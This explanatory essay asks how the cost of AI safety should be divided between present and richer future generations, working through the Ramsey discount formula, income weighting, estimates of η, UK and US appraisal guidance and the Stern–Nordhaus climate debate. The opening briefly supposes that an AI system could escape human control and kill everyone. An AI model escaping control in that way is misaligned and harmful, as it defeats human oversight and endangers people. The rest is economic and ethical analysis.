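# Who should pay for AI safety: dividing the cost between present and future people

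## Who pays for AI safety, and who benefits?

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. People worry that a terrorist could use an AI system to design a virus, or that a system could escape human control and, at worst, kill everyone. Many specialists take the worst case seriously. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 published AI researchers. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI (roughly, the chance that it ends humanity or ruins its future for good) was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

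Making AI safer takes money and labour, slows growth, or delays whatever good AI will do. People alive now bear most of these costs. Many of those who benefit will live later, and if AI goes well, they will be many times richer than the people who paid. This raises the question of why the poorer group should pay.

Economists faced this problem long before AI. A chapter on discounting, *The Ramsey Rule*, describes investing for the future in a growing economy as asking poor consumers to sacrifice for wealthier ones. In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Greaves contrasts this with a common objection to utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. Critics call utilitarianism too demanding because it tells rich people to give most of their wealth to the desperately poor. Greaves notes that the demand looks worse between generations, because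 the large sacrifices benefit people who are already better off. Beard and Kaczmarek add, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, that even today's billionaires may turn out to be less well off than many future people.

The puzzle rests on a forecast that future people will be richer on average. Some may be no richer than people today, and if AI goes badly, perhaps none will be. Even if the forecast is right, whether the poorer party should pay depends on what form the payment takes and what it pays for.

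### What safety costs, and who bears it

The most obvious cost of AI safety is spending on research and security. In Jones's 2025 model, each person divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x (c + x = y), so each dollar spent on safety is a dollar not consumed that year. Taxpayers may pay for this, and so may AI companies and their investors. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, describes the task as moving money from the AI race into safety research.

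Spending on AI safety has been small. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites estimates that about $50 million was spent in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and that some 400 people worldwide were working in 2022 on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what humans intend. Both figures are now old. By comparison, Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, allow up to $10 billion over a decade for American government work on AI safety and governance. People alive today would pay all of that. If the spending had to go on forever, as *The Economics of p(doom)* assumes when it models safety as a fixed share of consumption every year, later and richer generations would pay their own share.

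Forgone growth is a different sort of cost, one that doesn't appear in any budget. Jones points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans in effect "spent" nearly 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of around 0.3%, mostly by cutting back on economic activity. With AI, the forgone growth could be far larger. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines AI raising growth in consumption per person to 10% a year, compared with the roughly 2% the United States has averaged for 150 years. If a society gave up that faster growth for the sake of safety, its consumption per person would a little more than double over forty years instead of rising to about 55 times its starting level.

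Slower growth leaves people alive now with less to consume in the early years. But most of the lost consumption is decades away, and the people who would have enjoyed it will still be about twice as rich on the slow path as people are today. The burden of slower growth therefore falls only partly on the poor.

Delaying AI development postpones the eventual growth without preventing it. The training pauses of 2026, and the calls that year for slower development, have made delay a current policy question. Someone born in 2150 into a very rich world would hardly notice a five-year delay, but a sick eighty-year-old waiting for a cure that AI might find could die before it arrives. Shulman and Thornley mention cures and better consumer goods among the things that very cautious regulation might deny to people alive now. On another view, the unborn lose most from delay. Beard and Kaczmarek recount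 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a technologically mature, star-settling civilisation would contain so much more welfare than the present world that bringing it forward would be worth almost any sacrifice now.

### What safety buys

One benefit of AI safety is that it protects the consumption of richer future people. For example, an AI disaster could kill few people but leave the world economy permanently 5% smaller. Preventing it would help people who would have been rich anyway, so this is where it is hardest to explain why poorer present people should pay.

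Safety also prevents deaths among people alive now, in which case the payers and the beneficiaries are largely the same people. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They calculate that if one were prevented in 2035, about 80% of the American life-years saved would belong to Americans already alive in 2025. Paying for this protection doesn't transfer money from poor to rich, except in the mild sense that people give up money this year so that their own, possibly richer, later selves survive.

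Finally, safety protects the existence of later generations. Jones's 2025 model separates this benefit from the payers' own survival by adding a term for the welfare of future generations, which he sets to zero in his baseline. Zero suits a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist. Someone with an impersonal view, which counts the welfare of everyone who would ever live, would set the term higher. On either view, calling these later people "richer" settles little, because the alternative for them is never living at all. Beard and Kaczmarek argue similarly that discounting future welfare greatly weakens the duty to make the future slightly better, but weakens the duty to ensure that there is a future much less.

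Whether present people should pay may depend on the benefit. Someone could refuse to pay anything for the consumption of rich descendants and still pay a lot to stay alive. In practice, one safety measure will often provide all three benefits, so finding its total value requires valuing each benefit separately and then adding them.

### From dollars to welfare

Utilitarians do that adding in units of welfare. The standard version, as Greaves sets it out, is:

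V = ∫ e^(−ρt) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

Total weighted welfare is calculated by multiplying the welfare u that one person gets from consumption c at each date t by the number of people alive N and the weight e^(−ρt), then adding up the results over all dates. Here ρ is pure time preference, the rate at which welfare itself counts for less merely because it comes later. Equal weighting of welfare means setting ρ = 0, so that a unit of welfare counts the same whoever has it and whenever they live.

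"Consumption" in the formula includes goods without a market price, such as clean air, at estimated prices. The formula assumes that everyone gets the same welfare from the same consumption and that everyone alive at a given date consumes the same amount, a simplification that Greaves calls far from innocuous. Prioritarians, who hold that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is, reject the plain sum. The standard discussion also takes N as given, but extinction changes N, so anyone who uses the same sum to value extinction also accepts the contested claim that more good lives make an outcome better.

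Next comes the shape of u. In both papers Jones uses a form common in economics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η), with u(c) = ū + log c when η = 1

(The power form, minus a constant that ū can absorb, approaches the logarithm as η approaches 1.) The slope of this function, c^(−η), is called marginal utility, the welfare that one more dollar brings. The exponent η, the elasticity of marginal utility, is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by one percent. If η is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of her next dollar. If η is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter. Estimates of η vary, so 1 and 2 are only examples.

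Income weighting counts a dollar for less the richer its recipient is, because an extra dollar does less for a richer person's welfare. It requires no bias against the rich, since their welfare still counts in full.

The constant ū does not affect the slope of the utility function, so it makes no difference to comparisons that involve only dollars. It matters when a choice affects the risk of death. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. When η is above 1, the term c^(1−η)/(1−η) is negative at every level of consumption, so without ū the function would rank every life below death, however rich. Jones estimates ū from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. An American figure of around $10 million implies roughly $250,000 for a year of life, or about six times the average yearly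 consumption of $40,000. If today's average American consumption is set to 1, ū is 6 for η = 1 and 7 for η = 2.

With η = 2, the function is 7 − 1/c. As c grows without limit, 1/c approaches zero and utility approaches 7 but never reaches it. Any η above 1 produces such a ceiling. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher whose 1928 paper founded this branch of economics, called it "Bliss". On these numbers, the average American is already at 6, so no increase in wealth could add more than one unit. The logarithmic form has no ceiling, though utility rises slowly.

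| Consumption (US average today = 1) | Utility, η = 1 | Value of an extra dollar, η = 1 | Utility, η = 2 | Value of an extra dollar, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 0.01 | 6.99 | 0.0001 |

As people get richer, their utility rises but the value of an extra dollar falls. If η = 2, a descendant ten times richer than the average American today gains only a hundredth as much welfare from an extra dollar. Her life contains slightly more welfare per year (6.9 against 6), so her death would be a slightly larger loss. She would value a year of life at 69 times her own yearly consumption, compared with six times for the American. Income weighting is therefore a reason to give less weight to an extra dollar for her, but not to her survival.

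These figures work for comparing the American average with higher levels of consumption, but fail badly for lower ones. With η = 2, utility falls below zero for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of that average, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, the function implies that a great many poor people have lives worse than death, which is absurd.

### The Ramsey formula

Ramsey asked how much of its output a nation should save. The same reasoning applies to safety spending, because people again give something up now for a gain later. The Ramsey formula does not appear in his paper, but it takes only a few lines to derive.

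Suppose consumption per person grows at a steady rate g, so that c(t) = c(0) · e^(gt). One extra dollar for one person at date t adds this much to the sum of welfare:

e^(−ρt) · c(t)^(−η) = c(0)^(−η) · e^(−(ρ + ηg)t)

An extra dollar today adds c(0)^(−η). Divide the first amount by the second, and the later dollar turns out to be worth e^(−(ρ + ηg)t) of today's dollar. Its value therefore falls each year at the rate

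r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the consumption discount rate. The term ηg is growth discounting, which makes future dollars count for less because future people are expected to be richer. When people expect to get poorer, g is negative and growth discounting makes later dollars count for more.

*The A.I. Dilemma* uses growth rates of 2% a year, which is ordinary, and 10%. If ρ = 0, nobody's welfare counts for less because of when they live. At 2% growth, a dollar that arrives in forty years is then worth 45 cents today if η is 1 and 20 cents if η is 2. At 10% growth, it is worth less than two cents if η is 1 and about a thirtieth of a cent if η is 2. So the faster AI makes the economy grow, the weaker the case for giving up a dollar now to increase what descendants consume.

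Adding a positive ρ would shrink these values further, and scholars have argued for a century about whether to use one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), economists have tended to favour a positive rate and philosophers to insist on zero. Ramsey called discounting later welfare "ethically indefensible". Even those who insist on weighting everyone's welfare equally usually allow for the chance that no one will be alive to benefit. If humanity has a probability h of dying out each year (the extinction hazard), expected welfare at date t is multiplied by e^(−ht), exactly as if ρ were higher by h.

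AI safety complicates that last step, because lowering h is often the whole purpose of the spending. Beard and Kaczmarek hold that the discount rate should include only the background hazard, which the choice at hand doesn't change. Any hazard that the choice does change has to be counted in full, by including all the welfare that extinction would destroy.

Growth discounting relies on marginal utility. *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* argues that marginal utility is the right measure only for very small changes in a person's wealth, such as gaining or losing a dollar. Losing one's life is not a small change, so valuing that loss requires the whole utility function u, including the constant ū that the Ramsey formula leaves out.

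## How much less does a dollar count when it goes to someone richer?

Treating everyone equally can mean counting everyone's dollars equally, as an economist does by simply adding them up, or counting everyone's welfare equally. If an extra dollar does less for richer people, no scheme can do both. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues for counting welfare equally, and therefore for weighting dollars by income.

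Two other schemes are also in use. In the example below, the amount a rich descendant must gain to justify taking $100 from a poor person today varies by a factor of about 25 across the four schemes.

### Four ways of weighting

Suppose a worker in a poor country consumes $10,000 a year, an average American consumes $40,000, and a future American, living after consumption everywhere has quadrupled, consumes $160,000. Suppose also that η = 1, which makes the value of an extra dollar inversely proportional to consumption, that ρ = 0, and that there is no risk of extinction. A safety measure would take $100 from one of the two people alive now and give the future American a larger sum. How large must that sum be to make up for the loss?

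If all dollars count equally, any amount over $100 is enough, no matter who pays. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts dollars this way when it adds up gains and losses within a single year. But it takes $16 to do as much for the descendant as $1 does for the poor worker, so counting their dollars equally means counting a unit of the descendant's welfare sixteen times as heavily as a unit of the worker's.

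If everyone's welfare counts equally, a dollar counts less when it goes to someone richer, because it adds less to their welfare. Suppose a dollar counts as 1 for the American, 4 for the poor worker and 0.25 for the descendant. A $100 cost is then justified only if the descendant gains at least $400 when the American pays, or at least $1,600 when the worker pays.

Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi, appear in climate models that divide the world into regions. If a modeller maximised total welfare without them, the best policy would include enormous transfers from rich regions to poor ones, whatever happened to the climate. To prevent this, modellers multiply each region's welfare by the inverse of its marginal utility. With η = 1, that means multiplying by its consumption, so the American's welfare counts four times as much as the worker's. A dollar then counts the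 same in both regions, so moving money between them no longer raises the total. The models still apply growth discounting over time, so the descendant's dollar counts for a quarter, and she must gain $400 whoever pays.

Negishi weights let economists study climate policy while leaving today's distribution of income alone, which may be sensible if large transfers are politically impossible. But they are hard to defend ethically, because the diminishing value of money is counted when it excuses the present generation from helping richer descendants and ignored when it would require rich countries to help poor ones. Much ordinary cost-benefit analysis has the same inconsistency. An analyst who counts dollars equally within each year and then discounts later years by the Ramsey formula gets exactly the Negishi numbers here.

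Prioritarians accept the income weights and add a weight on welfare itself. They disagree about how strong it should be, but a simple version divides each unit of welfare by the recipient's level of welfare. With the logarithmic utility function from the previous section, the worker's welfare is 4.6, the American's 6 and the descendant's 7.4. If the American's dollar counts as 1, the poor worker's then counts as 5.2 and the descendant's as 0.20. The constant ū makes no difference when utilitarians compare dollars, but it matters here because it changes the ratios between people's welfare levels.

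| Scheme | Worker's $1 | American's $1 | Descendant's $1 | Gain needed if the American pays $100 | Gain needed if the worker pays $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal dollars | 1 | 1 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| Equal welfare | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | $400 | $1,600 |
| Negishi | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | $400 | $400 |
| Prioritarian | 5.2 | 1 | 0.20 | about $490 | about $2,560 |

The prioritarian row is fairly close to the utilitarian one because this version of priority is mild. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a study for the British finance ministry, show that the two adjustments add together. When a person's consumption rises by one percent, the social value of her next dollar falls by η percent, plus a further amount for the priority she loses by becoming better off. At the American's level, the total is 1 + 1/6, or about 1.17 percent. Giving much more priority to the badly off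 would make the second term much larger.

### The weight on a richer person's dollar

For a utilitarian, the weight on a future person's dollar is her marginal utility divided by that of a present person:

weight = c_future^(−η) / c_now^(−η) = (c_now / c_future)^η

If consumption grows continuously at 2% a year, after a century it is e^2, or about 7.4, times higher. At η = 1, a dollar to someone living then is worth 1/7.4 as much as a dollar to someone now, or about 14 cents. At η = 2 the fraction is squared, so the dollar is worth about 2 cents. At the 10% growth that Jones imagines, also compounded continuously, people become e^4, or about 55, times richer in forty years. A dollar to them is worth about 2 cents at η = 1 and 0.03 cents at η = 2.

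| Recipient is richer by a factor of | η = 1 | η = 1.25 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 cents | 42 cents | 35 cents | 25 cents |
| 7.4 (2% continuous growth for 100 years) | 14 cents | 8.2 cents | 5.0 cents | 1.8 cents |
| 55 (10% continuous growth for 40 years) | 1.8 cents | 0.67 cents | 0.25 cents | 0.03 cents |

A small weight doesn't rule out paying, since one dollar of safety spending might save descendants many dollars. At η = 1, a dollar spent now is worthwhile if it brings at least $55 to people who are 55 times richer. Over forty years, that is a continuously compounded return of 10% a year, which is high but not unheard of. At η = 2, it has to bring them about $3,000, which requires 20% a year over the same period, a return hardly any investment achieves.

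These weights apply to a fixed number of dollars, but AI might do damage in proportion to the size of the economy. The previous section imagined a disaster that left the world permanently 5% poorer. Someone who is 55 times richer than people today would lose 55 times as many dollars in that disaster, each worth less to her. Multiplying the dollars lost by the weight on each gives the weight on a loss of a given *share* of consumption:

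(c_future / c_now) × (c_now / c_future)^η = (c_now / c_future)^(η − 1)

At η = 1 the exponent is zero, so losing 5% is equally bad for everyone, however rich they are. At η = 1.25, a 5% loss to someone 55 times richer than people today counts about 37% as much as a 5% loss today. At η = 2 it counts less than 2% as much. The wealth of future people is therefore almost no reason to ignore damage that grows with the economy if η is close to 1, but a very strong reason if η is 2.

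### Estimating η

Economists can't observe η directly, so they infer it from what people do or from how satisfied people say they are, and some ask experts.

People's choices about risk are one source of evidence about η. Suppose a person is offered a coin flip that would double her consumption if she won. If her η is 1, she would accept only if losing would cut her consumption by no more than half. If it is 2, she would accept a loss of no more than a third. Real people rarely face such simple gambles, so researchers look at insurance. An insurer charges more than the average loss it covers, so buying insurance makes people poorer on average. The more of their wealth they insure at a given markup, the higher their η must be. But people may also buy insurance because they misjudge the odds, or skip it because they are short of cash.

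We can also estimate η from how people save, this time using the Ramsey formula to describe their behaviour. Rearranged, it is g = (r − ρ)/η, where r is now the interest rate. Suppose that people can earn 3.5% on their savings, that ρ is 0.5%, and that their consumption grows by 2% a year. Then η is (3.5 − 0.5)/2, or 1.5. If people minded uneven consumption less, they would save more at that interest rate and their consumption would grow faster. Freeman and Groom point out that total consumption also reflects taxes, population changes and limits on borrowing, all of which can distort the estimate.

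Tax schedules are the outcome of a collective decision, so they may come closer to measuring what a society thinks about rich and poor. The method assumes that a government sets taxes so that everyone sacrifices the same amount of welfare k. For someone with income y who pays tax T:

u(y) − u(y − T) = k

With the utility function used here, this implies:

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

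For example, if someone pays 25% of her income in tax, and 35% on her last dollar, the implied η is 1.5. Under a flat tax the two rates are the same and η is 1. But governments don't really design taxes for equal sacrifice. They need revenue, they worry that high rates discourage work, and they bargain with interest groups. Tax data also can't show whether politicians think that rich people get little from an extra dollar or that badly off people deserve priority. A prioritarian who takes η from a tax schedule and then adds her own priority weight could therefore count that priority twice.

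Life-satisfaction surveys measure the rate at which money stops adding to well-being, which is what η is supposed to describe. *The marginal utility of income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) uses them for this purpose. The method assumes that a step from 6 to 7 on the scale means the same as a step from 7 to 8, and that each step means the same for different people. If either assumption is wrong, the curvature may reflect the scale rather than welfare.

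The table lists British estimates and expert opinions that Freeman and Groom collected.

| Evidence | η |
|---|---|
| Insurance purchases | 2.19 |
| Saving and interest rates | 1.58 |
| Recent tax schedule, equal sacrifice | 1.52 |
| Tax schedules, 1949–2010 | about 1.57 |
| Life satisfaction (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell) | 1.32 |
| Economists surveyed by Drupp and colleagues (2018) | mean 1.35, median 1 |
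| Philosophers surveyed by Nesje and colleagues (2023) | median 1.25 |
| Freeman and Groom's own survey | median 1; experts' median 1.4 |

The philosophers chose their η together with ρ for DICE, a widely used model of climate and the economy. The median philosopher paired an η of 1.25 with a ρ of 0.075%.

Groom and Maddison (2019) pooled the British estimates and got 1.53, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.44 to 1.61. Taken at face value, that interval rules out 1. But its narrowness depends on treating insurance, saving, taxes and happiness as measurements of one quantity. The data are consistent with that assumption but don't prove it. Freeman and Groom settled on 1.25 rather than 1.5, even though Groom co-wrote both studies. They gave less weight to private behaviour and more to social choices, well-being and expert judgement, and they describe 1.25 as a deliberate choice rather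 than the result of any single method.

Estimates from outside Britain vary more. Those based on domestic taxes mostly lie between 1 and 2, and some experiments on risk and inequality give much higher values. Foreign aid often implies a value below 1, which suggests that governments care less about inequality when the poor live abroad. No one knows whether they care more or less about inequality with people who aren't born yet. None of the estimates is based on choices between strangers in different centuries, and the saving data mostly concern what people put aside for themselves and their families.

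These studies also include very few people who consume $2.2 million a year, as an American 55 times richer than today's average would. A formula that fits incomes between, say, $10,000 and $200,000 could be badly wrong at $2 million, and there is little evidence that η stays constant that far up. The weights are therefore much less certain for a world made very rich by AI than for one made modestly richer by ordinary growth.

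### One number, three jobs

In the standard model, η measures aversion to risk, to inequality among people alive at the same time, and to inequality between generations. To a strict utilitarian, someone who consumes $160,000 gets the same welfare from her next dollar whether she lives now or in 2150, so the same η should apply to both. But people who treat η as a value judgement may choose a different η for each of the three.

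Beard and Kaczmarek quote the economist William Nordhaus, who describes η as aversion to inequality among generations. They also quote a reply by Nicholas Stern and Chris Taylor, who point out that with η = 3, it would be worth taking money from a rich person to help someone with a fifth of his resources even if more than 99% of it were lost in the transfer. Anyone who uses such a high value to argue that present people needn't help future people should, it seems, also want huge transfers from rich to poor today.

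The same test works for the more common values. Suppose a government takes a pound from someone who is twice as rich as the person receiving it. Freeman and Groom calculate that at η = 1, half the pound could be lost along the way before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. At η = 1.25 the acceptable loss is 58%, and at η = 2 it is 75%. Readers who find 75% absurd have a reason to reject η = 2 for descendants too, unless they can explain why inequality across time is worse than inequality now.

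Someone who wants to use different values of η among contemporaries and between generations can do so. In the first example, if η is 1.5 among contemporaries but 1 between generations, the descendant still has to gain only $400 when the American pays $100. If the poor worker pays the $100 instead, the descendant has to gain $3,200, twice as much as before. Caring more about inequality today therefore doesn't change the rich American's obligation to the future, but it strengthens the case for making him pay instead of the worker.

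Beard and Kaczmarek would express the concern for equality through ρ rather than η. On their view, η is an empirical fact about how much well-being people get from consumption, and ethical debate shouldn't change it. They would instead discount welfare that arrives later, because later people will generally be better off. The philosopher Derek Parfit had already objected to this kind of discounting. Some future people may be as poor as anyone today, and it seems wrong to discount their welfare because their contemporaries are rich. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that those rich contemporaries should take the main responsibility for helping them.

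That answer may be right about who ought to help the future poor, but it doesn't solve the problem with the discount rate. If the rich of 2150 fail to help, a poor person in 2150 is as badly off as one today, and a discount based on her date of birth still gives her less weight. A prioritarian can avoid this by basing the weight on how well off someone is, as in the example above, instead of on when she lives.

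Risk is harder to combine with inequality, because the two can pull η in opposite directions. The table of weights assumed that future people will certainly be richer. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that people in a century will be 7.4 times richer than today, and a 10% chance that some disaster will leave them half as rich. A dollar that reaches them either way has an expected weight of:

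0.9 × (1/7.4)^η + 0.1 × 2^η

With uncertain growth, the dollar is worth about 32 cents at η = 1 and about 42 cents at η = 2. When growth was certain, raising η from 1 to 2 cut its value from 14 cents to 2. The same change now increases its value because a high η makes a dollar extremely valuable if descendants are poor. If a safety measure helps mainly in that case, the argument against giving money to the rich hardly applies to it.

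Economists can separate the two attitudes with utility functions that use one parameter for risk and another for differences in consumption over time. A society could then be as cautious as the insurance data suggest and still put a fair amount of weight on gains to descendants who are certain to be rich. With a single η, greater caution also means caring less about those gains, and a reader can't tell which attitude is driving the result. This matters for models of AI risk such as *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose baseline result assumes a realistic level of risk aversion. Only utility without a ceiling can overturn that result, and even then the model still implies that society should spend a great deal on safety.

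### What governments do

The British government uses η both to discount the future and to compare groups alive today. Its manual for judging public projects, the Green Book, gives a group with median income m a welfare weight of (m / national median)^(−η). Recent editions have used an η of 1.3 for these weights, in line with Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, but only 1 for discounting. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* of February 2026 still used 1 for discounting. Combined with 2% growth, a ρ of 0.5% and 1% for catastrophic risk, this gave the long-standing discount rate of 3.5%. Officials were assuming that the value of extra money falls faster with income when they compared citizens alive today than when they compared generations, so the respondent who told Freeman and Groom that the Green Book was inconsistent on this point was right.

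Freeman and Groom recommended an η of 1.25 for both purposes in June 2026. They call this a simplifying convention and say they have not found the two kinds of inequality aversion to be equal. They also cut expected growth from 2% to 1.5%, so the growth term in the discount rate, ηg, falls only slightly, from 2% to 1.875%. The government has since lowered its headline discount rate to 3% (University of York, 2026), and the Treasury published its formal response on 28 October (EconoTimes, *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response*, 2026). The new rate matches the review's recommendation but doesn't by itself commit the Treasury to a particular η, since many combinations of η, growth and risk add up to 3%.

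The review also treats protection against disasters separately. For an ordinary project, Freeman and Groom recommend a discount rate of 3% for the first thirty years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. For projects that pay off when society is in trouble, they would subtract 1.5 percentage points at every stage. They suggest that pandemic protection and defence may qualify. A pound of benefit a century from now is worth about 8 pence today on the ordinary schedule and about 34 pence on the lower one. They do not discuss AI safety, but some of it seems to qualify. For benefits more than 125 years away, and for large projects that might change the growth rate of the whole economy, they advise against relying on a standard rate and recommend a full analysis of welfare.

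The United States introduced income weights and withdrew them within fifteen months. In April 2023, the Biden administration published a draft revision of Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on cost-benefit analysis, that included the weights. The final version of November 2023 kept them and raised the default discount rate from 1.7% to 2%, according to Xie in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Agencies could choose whether to use the weights. The formula works like the British one. A group's weight is its median income divided by the national median, raised to the power −η (Sullivan 2023).

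The circular set η at 1.4, so a dollar counted as $2.64 when it went to a group with half the median income and as 38 cents when it went to a group with twice the median. The discount rate came from government bond yields, without any η. An agency that followed the circular could therefore assign precise weights to income differences among living Americans without taking an explicit position on inequality between them and their descendants.

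On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the 2003 version. Under the 2003 guidance, agencies add up the dollars without weights and describe separately who gains and who loses.

Critics had objected to the weights well before then. Sullivan complained that they would hide a value judgement in the numbers and make officials think they were taking a scientific decision. His warning about false precision is fair, but unweighted dollars also contain a value judgement, as the first example showed, and it is harder to see. Freeman and Groom advise Britain to report both weighted and unweighted totals whenever the distribution matters. Sullivan thinks that two sets of figures would confuse the public. They might, but a reader who sees a project pass on one total and fail on the other at least learns that the result depends on who pays.

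*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not* argues that the American weights assume everyone gets the same utility from the same income, and that they could lead to substantial waste when agencies decide whose property to protect. Under the 2023 formula, saving $1 of property for households on half the median income would count for as much as saving almost $7 for households on twice the median. It may be better to protect the more valuable property and give the poorer households money, although taxes and transfers also have costs. A government can do this among its own citizens, but it is much harder between generations because, as Beard and Kaczmarek note, nobody can directly tax the future to compensate the present.

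## What did the climate debate say about paying for richer descendants?

Economists argued most fiercely about paying for richer descendants after 2006, when Nicholas Stern published a review of the economics of climate change for the British government. The Stern Review called for spending about 1% of world GDP each year on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Most of the benefit would come decades or centuries later, when both Stern and his critics expected people to be richer.

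If consumption per person grows at 1.3% a year, in a century the average American will consume about $146,000 a year, up from $40,000 today. If climate change takes a fifth of that, she'll still have about $116,000, nearly three times what people have today. Cutting emissions takes money from people today to spare her part of that loss. A utilitarian would tax a household on $40,000 to compensate one that had fallen from $146,000 to $116,000 only if the second gained far more money than the first gave up. So a utilitarian should want some emission cuts, where they are cheap relative to the damage they prevent, but fewer than if descendants were going to be no richer than people today.

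### Stern against Nordhaus

How many fewer depends on the discount rate. Stern set ρ at 0.1% a year and η at 1. He counted everyone's welfare equally. The 0.1% allows only for the chance that humanity dies out, so it is strictly an extinction hazard (h), not a time preference. With growth of 1.3%, the Ramsey formula gives 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%, which *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) reports as Stern's preferred rate.

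William Nordhaus (2007) argued in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* that Stern's case for immediate drastic action depends on a near-zero time discount rate combined with a particular utility function. His own values were 1.5% for ρ and 2 for η. With growth of 2%, they give a discount rate of 1.5 + 2 × 2, or 5.5%.

The table moves from Stern's figures to Nordhaus's one change at a time, compounding yearly.

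| | ρ | η | Growth | Discount rate | Value today of $1 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 25 cents |
| Raise η to 2 | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 7 cents |
| Raise growth to 2% | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | 1.8 cents |
| Raise ρ to 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 0.5 cents |

On Stern's figures, spending a dollar today is worthwhile if it prevents at least $4 of damage a century from now, while on Nordhaus's it has to prevent about $211. Someone who weights everyone's welfare equally would reject Nordhaus's higher ρ, the last change in the table, but might accept the other two. Together, those two cut the value of the future dollar by a factor of about 14, and the higher ρ cuts it by a further factor of about 4. So even a reader who thinks pure time preference is indefensible could end up much closer to Nordhaus than to Stern.

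The two men had not always differed over η, though. Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, notes that Nordhaus's earlier work also used an η of 1. His ρ was then 3%, falling to about 1% over three hundred years. With those values, Nordhaus put the damage done by an extra ton of carbon at about $13, while Stern's central case put it at about $310. When Nordhaus's climate model, DICE, ran with Stern's ρ, the figure rose from $13 to about $150. Changing ρ alone therefore closed a little under half of the gap. None of the gap came from η, since both men had set it at 1. People who cite the original clash as proof that descendants' wealth excuses the present are citing a disagreement about something else. (The science mattered too. Making the worst case in DICE somewhat more alarming, on top of Stern's ρ, pushed the figure to $400.)

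Nordhaus could halve ρ and double η without changing the discount rate much, because he chose the two together to match the returns people earn on investments. At 2% growth, the old pair gives a starting rate of 5% and the new pair 5.5%. Resources for the Future's *How Should Benefits and Costs Be Discounted in an Intergenerational Context* describes a panel of economists who faced the same problem. Because η is hard to measure, some of them wanted to check the Ramsey formula's rate against the return on investment.

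A good argument for looking at market returns concerns how best to help descendants, not what is fair to them. A dollar invested at 5.5% grows to $211 in a century. If that return is available, spending the dollar on emission cuts that save descendants $50 is a poor way to help them, however much one cares about them. As Dasgupta describes it, Nordhaus wanted the world to invest first in physical and human capital and divert more money to the climate later. But the argument works only if somebody makes the investment and several generations leave it alone. If people today would otherwise spend the dollar on themselves, the choice is between $50 for descendants and nothing.

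### Today's poor and tomorrow's rich

In *Intergenerational discounting* (1995), the American economist Thomas Schelling treats cutting emissions as a form of income redistribution, like foreign aid. He argues that pure time preference concerns waiting for one's own consumption, so it has little to do with giving money to someone else. He also calls it an anomaly that growth discounting comes up at all in redistribution, since people seldom set out to move money from the worse off to the better off. If the aim is to help people who have less, plenty of them are alive today, and it would be odd for a rich country to refuse to help them and then make sacrifices for their richer great-grandchildren.

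But the descendants who benefit may still be poorer than the people who pay. Schelling (2000), in *Intergenerational and International Discounting*, points out that for at least the first fifty years, developed countries will pay to cut emissions, while the benefits will go to countries that are now undeveloped. He therefore sees the spending as a transfer from richer to poorer people, and calls the whole policy a foreign aid programme.

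Schelling's two observations are compatible once the payer's income is specified. The previous section compared an American on $40,000 with a poor worker on $10,000. If consumption in the worker's country grows at 1.3% a year, her descendant a century later will consume about $36,400, still slightly less than the American does today. With ρ = 0 and η = 1, a dollar does 1.10 times as much good for the descendant as for the American, and 4 times as much for the worker. With η = 2, the figures are 1.21 and 16. Growth therefore doesn't justify the American keeping his dollar, but it is a strong reason to give it to the worker rather than her descendant. Emission cuts would have to deliver 3.6 times as many dollars as direct aid to do as much good at η = 1, and 13 times as many at η = 2.

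If the worker's country grows at 2% instead, her descendants overtake today's American after seventy years, and helping them after that becomes a transfer from poor to rich. Countries that were poor in 1995 and have grown quickly since, such as China, are well on the way to overtaking him.

Stern and Taylor's point that η = 3 would justify very wasteful transfers to the poor also applies, less extremely, at η = 2. A person who refuses to help rich descendants because η is 2 should, to be consistent, want the American to send the worker a dollar even if only seven cents arrive. Some people accept this, and they can coherently oppose expensive climate policy and give the money to the poor instead.

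A government might resist the demand by saying that it owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners. But that argument rests on nationality, and many of the descendants will be its own citizens. Or it might say that η merely describes how people save. In that case η is evidence about investment returns, as it was for Nordhaus, and doesn't show that asking people today to pay would be unfair.

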